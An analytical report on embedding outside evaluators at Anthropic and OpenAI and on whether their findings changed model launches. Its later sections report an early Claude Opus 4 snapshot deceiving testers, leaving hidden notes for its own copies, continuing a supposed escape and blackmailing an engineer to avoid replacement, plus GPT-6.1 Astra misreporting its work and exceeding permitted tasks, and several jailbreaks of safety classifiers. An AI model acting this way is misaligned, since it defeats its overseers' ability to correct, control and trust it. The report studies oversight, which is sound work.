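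The investigators also had far too much to read. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Despite these limits, the investigation gave the public an outside account of what the agents under investigation had done, which pre-release testing through an API could not have produced.

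### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them, and he meant the arrangement to be permanent. He considered them key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

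Neither promise specified who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) to try to fill this gap. They wanted every frontier company to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. The signatories said no frontier company should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

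Apollo Research added its own proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on 30 September. Under this proposal, evaluators start from a developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report publicly. This approach suits the study of scheming, Apollo's subject, because "our model is safe" is too vague to test, while evaluators can check "nothing in training rewarded the model for deceiving us" against records. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if companies gave evaluators too few resources or paid little attention to their findings.

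### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

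METR does not need approval to publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what it had to leave out. These terms are much better than METR's terms at OpenAI in the summer, when it could not disclose the redactions on its own.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.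 Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the talks were hard because the information a company considers its crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

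Model architecture is a good example. Much of the outside testing since 2025 has depended on models that reason in readable text, and a change of architecture could move some of that reasoning into internal states that nobody can read. Evaluators would want to know about such a change early, but under Anthropic's exclusions they might have to infer it from the model's behaviour. However, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the exclusion as covering only "certain" details of the architecture.

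Another limit is the size of the team, since six people are few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up. He still supported the arrangement, and thought the real test was whether Anthropic added evaluators as its models improved. METR sent only one person in March, and this time the visit has no announced end.

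METR published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR. The reviews cover misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research, and continue the document reviews METR had been doing since 2025.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to reach agreements, and its relations with outside evaluators were publicly disputed in the meantime. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed people saying that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

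Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. It gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni gave a similar account, saying OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. In an open letter quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details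 before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

OpenAI answered on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors in the coming weeks.

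Outsiders can't determine which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, citing the privacy of employment matters, and the researchers can only describe the reasons they were given. A company that lets evaluators in has to be able to dismiss someone who really does leak its secrets. But whichever account is right, OpenAI's silence about the details would lead a cautious employee to say less to the next evaluator. Its other employees know that a colleague who was supposed to talk to METR lost his job, by his account because of how he did it, and they don't know what he did that OpenAI considered a breach.

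### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

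The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Some details of staff access come from Mother Jones and from an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
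|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitoring is under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing models' internals |
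| Team and length | Six people, four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Not stated |
| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |
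| Staff access | People OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | Not stated | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance | Not stated; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work |
| Redaction and publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information, its general rule for assessors | One public report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Some findings, published as the work proceeds |

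Evaluators will have clearly more time than in most earlier tests. Four months is about 87 weekdays, more than four times the 20 in the EU Code. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time, they will have some 520 person-days, compared with 32 for the summer pilot and 18 for the on-site part of the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators will also see models during training and internal use, before any launch that their work could delay.

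Apollo's plan shows what they can do with that access. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will begin by examining training, using records of how OpenAI intervened in it. Outside testers usually have to rely on what the company tells them about training. METR, for example, had to assume that OpenAI's statements about training were true when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo should be able to check such statements against at least some of the underlying data.

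Publication terms have also improved since the summer. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and Transluce can state publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its own. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

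Two of the restrictions could still keep important findings from the public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although METR argued in 2025 that the danger can begin with such models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, the committee will learn of it, but the public report will leave it out.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that half of a monitoring system's alerts go unread. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs don't settle it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from a single employee's mistake. It also makes information about the company's habits the hardest kind to publish, because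 that information often exists only in what people say to each other.

### What the evaluators had asked for

METR had set out its terms in mid-October, a month before the agreements. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly and tell readers about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also planned a broad survey of misalignment to work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do.

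OpenAI's agreement with METR covers only its largest reinforcement learning run, which is a sensible place to start. METR decides what to look for in that run and which experiments to do. But a model can behave well there and badly in another run, or behave badly only once the company uses it internally. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

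Charnock and colleagues, writing in September, had asked for more than any of the four agreements provides. They want assessments to run continuously, because models and internal systems change quickly, and accept periodic reviews only as an interim measure. They ask evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether the models are aligned. Together, the OpenAI agreements cover alignment and some of the monitoring, but none of the announced scopes clearly covers agents' permissions, even though the Hugging Face attack had shown how much these matter.

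Under the paper's default, evaluators also get any further information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce may ask for more access and OpenAI decides. Transluce has promised to publish refusals, which may put some pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't have to explain them.

Charnock and colleagues also want developers to respond publicly. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to the government if the company's own bodies had failed to deal with them. Transluce's agreement lets it take concerns to OpenAI's committee, but none of the announced terms provides for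 taking them to the government or for a published reply.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible organisations, but thought the agreements clearly fell short of Altman's promise. He wrote that they are short pilots and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator, and Amodei had described the purpose of the role in much the same way.

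Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of them can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to talk to each other. She thought interviews mattered because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and sets different terms for each assessor, and asked how independent such an assessment could be. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

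The dismissed researchers made the same complaint from experience. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why, given Altman's public commitment. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He concluded that Altman had promised too much and that the company wanted to retreat quietly.

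The difference Korbak describes matters because an evaluator hired to examine OpenAI's alignment tests can find faults in them but might never hear that another team has switched off a safeguard. An employee might see it mentioned in a message. Such accidental discoveries are a large part of what embedded evaluators were supposed to add, and they are difficult to write into a scope agreed beforehand.

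OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its key safety claims. Her statement fairly describes Apollo's agreement but doesn't address the complaint that Altman had promised something else.

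The evaluators mostly defended the agreements as a beginning. Transluce called its pilot a first step and said that it and OpenAI intended the early 2027 follow-up to have broader and deeper access. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, also thought the collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a step towards better ones.

Goodfire's agreement is the furthest from an outside check. Its researchers will examine models' internals, which outside testers had rarely been able to do, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi thought it looked like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The evaluators' September letter ruled out other significant business between an evaluator and the company it assesses.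 Even though Goodfire declined, OpenAI's interest in buying it would make it hard for Goodfire to show that it meets the spirit of that condition. Its work may benefit OpenAI a great deal, and the public may learn something from it, but it is not independent testing.

### The fear of leaks

Reuters reported in October that the companies worry evaluators working inside them will take proprietary information to rivals. The worry has some basis, because METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, so it could learn the secrets of two direct competitors. In August METR also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

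Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators see more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident. But they count security among the benefits of working on site, because the company controls the rooms and machines. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's devices stayed in the building, so an attack on METR's computers would not have exposed files stored only on those devices. Companies can also vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and require a cooling-off period before they take certain jobs.

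None of this stops people from remembering what they read, so a company has a real reason to withhold particular Slack channels from outsiders. It is a much weaker reason to require that OpenAI be informed before an assessor can talk properly to an employee who approaches them. Such a rule does little to protect a chip design or a training method, because the employee could still describe it once OpenAI agreed to the conversation, and it may well discourage someone who wants to report a problem.

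Companies may also fear evaluators' written findings. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessment can uncover improprieties that create legal risks, and recommend agreeing beforehand on what happens if a court demands the findings. OpenAI had an immediate reason to consider this, because California's attorney general sued it in the same period over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

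### The White House Accord and the Illinois law

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. It did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the companies "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

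thezvi thought it plausible that the four agreements satisfy the accord. An independent assessment of safety controls is a much smaller thing than employee-like access, and a company could provide one by letting an auditor review a few documents. The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that gave its auditor too little access would face embarrassment at most.

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. A company that makes little use of outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

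The law's audit requirement is firmer. Every year, a large developer must hire a third party to independently audit its compliance with the section that contains the framework duty. The developer still chooses the auditor. Because the audit concerns compliance with the law, an auditor could apparently complete it without testing a model or working in the developer's offices.

An annual audit would be too slow to catch a fault in a monitoring system that changes every few weeks, as OpenAI's did during the summer pilot. It could still compare a company's conduct with its published commitments, which none of the four OpenAI agreements provides for, if auditors can examine what the company's staff and agents do and not only whether it published the required documents.

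## 2023 to 2026: what outside findings changed about launches

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can see far more than ARC could in 2023. But Shevlane and colleagues also wanted worrying results to delay, restrict or stop a release, and access alone does not ensure that. In the cases documented up to November 2026, no developer held a model back before launch because of an outside evaluator's finding. Outside findings did lead companies to retrain models and, more often, to repair safeguards. In other cases, the company launched the model and the tester's caveat was made public.

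| Effect | Model | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release stopped or delayed | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government restricted the model three days after launch, and Anthropic withdrew it for 19 days | Developer; a US official confirmed the order |
| Model retrained | GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI trained the model to refuse more kinds of request | Developer |
| Model retrained | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic changed the training, having seen the same fault itself | Developer |
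| Safeguard repaired | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI patched the attacks found by two government institutes | Developer; the US agency confirmed improvements in general terms |
| Safeguard repaired | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Anthropic patched its classifiers and redesigned part of the system | Developer; the US agency confirmed improvements in general terms |
| Caveat printed | GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC had tested early versions without fine-tuning | Developer |
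| Caveat printed | o1-preview, September 2024 | METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities | Tester |
| Caveat printed | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo gave no formal assessment | Developer |

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, is missing from the table because OpenAI acted on its own tests.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, to reduce blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It was also more proactive than earlier models in trying to subvert its developers, and it sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes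 for later copies of itself.

Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the model "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its staff had already seen much the same behaviour, and they attributed most of it to a severe fault in the snapshot, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt. In Anthropic's own tests, early versions given the role of a shopping assistant for illegal markets would order drugs and stolen identity data. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the ordinary instructions of a helpful assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company named SocialMedia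 Co., made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

While investigating the fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and, because it did not think the omission was the sole cause, also made several other kinds of changes to the training. Afterwards, according to Anthropic, the model very rarely obeyed such instructions, and usually only when the attacker also wrote a long part of its answer.

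The public therefore never got the version that Apollo advised against, but Apollo did not test the final model. Anthropic judged from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final model. They thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable measures against them.

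*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on LessWrong, gives a better reason for a second test. An obvious fault can hide subtler ones, so some of the behaviour that Anthropic attributed to obedience may have had another cause. Apollo could have looked for another cause only after Anthropic had removed the obvious fault. Apollo's scenarios already existed, so repeating at least some of them would probably have taken only days.

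Anthropic's own tests showed the repair was incomplete. If the model believed it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic added measures against this only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic considered its security good enough to prevent a real escape. In a scenario where the model had to either blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails it read described a successor with the same values.

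Anthropic did not say in its response to Apollo whether it had followed the advice against internal deployment. It reviewed internal and external pilot use of the snapshots it studied, so people were already using some early versions, though not necessarily the one Apollo tested.

The retraining is hard to credit to Apollo, since Anthropic had noticed the problem itself and would probably have fixed it anyway. Apollo's clear contribution was a blunt public recommendation that Anthropic would have had little reason to write about its own model.

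### Safeguards that companies repaired in 2025

The British and American institutes had a clearer effect on safeguards. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks, which defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI could reproduce them in early versions of the product.

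OpenAI patched all seven faults that outsiders found, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the launch on 17 July. The company was still planning to give UK AISI the updated system for further tests, so customers got the product before outsiders had checked the repairs.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI continued until the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the whole period and that the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product or how it bans accounts, and others led it to train its classifiers further. OpenAI did not say that every report led to a fix. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker would probably have triggered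 enough alerts to get their account banned.

Private testers had a similar effect. Sixteen experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 conversations or sets of conversations, 16 of which went over the company's threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched the fault or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing but still judged the product more resistant to such attacks than other models it had tested comparably.

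CAISI tested the security of the agent itself. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both after the launch, within one business day of hearing about them, which is the fastest repair on record.

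Both institutes also attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's safety filters, before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. After one universal jailbreak, it decided a patch was not enough and restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. When it published this account in September, it was still using another recently found jailbreak to improve its defences. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took.

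NIST confirmed that both companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of the work. It referred readers to the companies' own posts for details, so its statement gives their accounts official backing but adds little evidence.

Companies have good reason to accept this kind of help. A safety classifier is a separate, much smaller model, so engineers can retrain or replace it without changing the main model and without necessarily delaying the launch. The company gets a better product, and the tester can show a definite result. A finding about the main model's behavior is much more awkward because the company may have to return to training.

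### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

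Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban on foreign access and the suspension of Fable 5 are therefore one event, though later stories often mention only the ban, as Business Standard did in September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

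An outside finding apparently prompted the order, but it did not come from the official testers. The letter gave no details. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With this method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department's spokesman, quoted in Fortune (2026), spoke only in general terms about safeguarding security, so the connection to Amazon's report depends mostly on Anthropic's account.

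According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's narrow method exposed something that the pre-launch testers had either missed or thought unimportant.

Anthropic argued that the finding was unimportant because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic wrote that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier model releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check the comparison.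 The government did not publish a technical reply.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

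Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of protections that the government's order had treated as inadequate. CAISI, which was told that month to stop publishing reports on models, has not given its own account.

Fable 5 is the only documented case of a frontier model being withdrawn from the market because of an outside finding. A government order under export-control law forced the withdrawal after launch, and the evaluators' agreements played no part in it.

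### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's report of OpenAI's internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work to users.

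Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name the evaluations, so outsiders cannot repeat them or see how far the model fell short.

The fault was partly a side effect of improving the model's persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a poor product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety standard probably both favoured the pause. Mint also reports that the training incident of 20 September, in which an agent got round restrictions on internet access, involved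 a different model.

UK AISI had found a related fault in GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, which sometimes attacked simulated targets that its instructions ruled out. News stories easily conflate the two models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, for example, reports the British results alongside the cancellation and calls GPT-6 Astra "the underlying model". OpenAI may well have looked harder for the fault in the new model because AISI had reported it in the old one, but nobody involved has said so, and the published accounts mention only internal tests.

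OpenAI's tests had also slowed the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, internal evaluations led OpenAI to say it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* describes how the company strengthened protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions before the September release. A spokesperson later told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

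The company's own testers have two advantages over outsiders in influencing a launch. They work with a model throughout its development, so they can raise a problem before anyone has committed to a launch date, and they report to the people who set that date.

### Who can stop a launch

Private evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI have no right to block a release, and Trump's June order did not change this.

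The companies' safety frameworks do not give outsiders this power either. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, including outside evaluations, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in force when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the chief executive and another senior officer made the decision. They had to share any outside feedback with the board and with the trust that helps choose the board, but a negative report did not trigger a pause, so Apollo's advice had no formal consequence.

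OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so at least one outside evaluator now has a direct way to inform people who can delay a launch, although Transluce's study does not test a particular release.

In practice, the Commerce Department has the strongest American power over launches, and it could act without CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law requires such approval before an ordinary release, but "approve" describes fairly well what happened to Fable 5 after the order.

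Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it promised government partners earlier access to its most significant models and their safeguards, computing power for their tests, and staff to work beside them, but it did not promise to wait for their consent.

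The European Union has the written legal procedure that Anthropic said was missing in the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a company to provide documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

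The Commission can then request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores the request or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the market, and the Commission will often learn the details only around the time of release, when signatories of the Code of Practice send in their report on the model. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4. Under the Code, each signatory judges whether its model's risks are acceptable and should not release the model if it finds they are not.

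Outside findings can formally enter this system through a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission can then open an evaluation. METR or Apollo could take evidence to the panel if their contracts allowed it, but they could not compel anyone to act on it.

### A repair service, or influence nobody can see

In the published cases, outside testers mostly seem to find weaknesses that the company fixes before going ahead with the launch. Even Apollo's verdict, the harshest on record, led to more training and then a release without a second opinion. The testing windows fit this pattern. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI launched it, which left hardly any time for a finding to change the model or the launch date.

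But most of these accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes on the same day in September 2025, and both describe problems that were solved. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had final say over the contents of its GPT-5 system card. Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but those tests would not show what had happened before launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

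The absence of a public case proves little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose outside findings delay one launch in ten. If every delay became public, the chance of hearing of none in 20 launches would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, so hearing of none would be fairly good evidence that outsiders rarely delay launches. But if confidentiality hid four delays out of five, the public would learn of a delay in only 2% of launches, and the chance of hearing of none in 20 would be 0.98^20, or about 67%.

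Some outside advice and launch decisions have become public despite confidentiality. Anthropic published Apollo's advice, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that delayed a model on an evaluator's advice would also have some reason to announce it, since it would look responsible. But an announcement would reveal its schedule to competitors and invite questions about what was wrong with the model.

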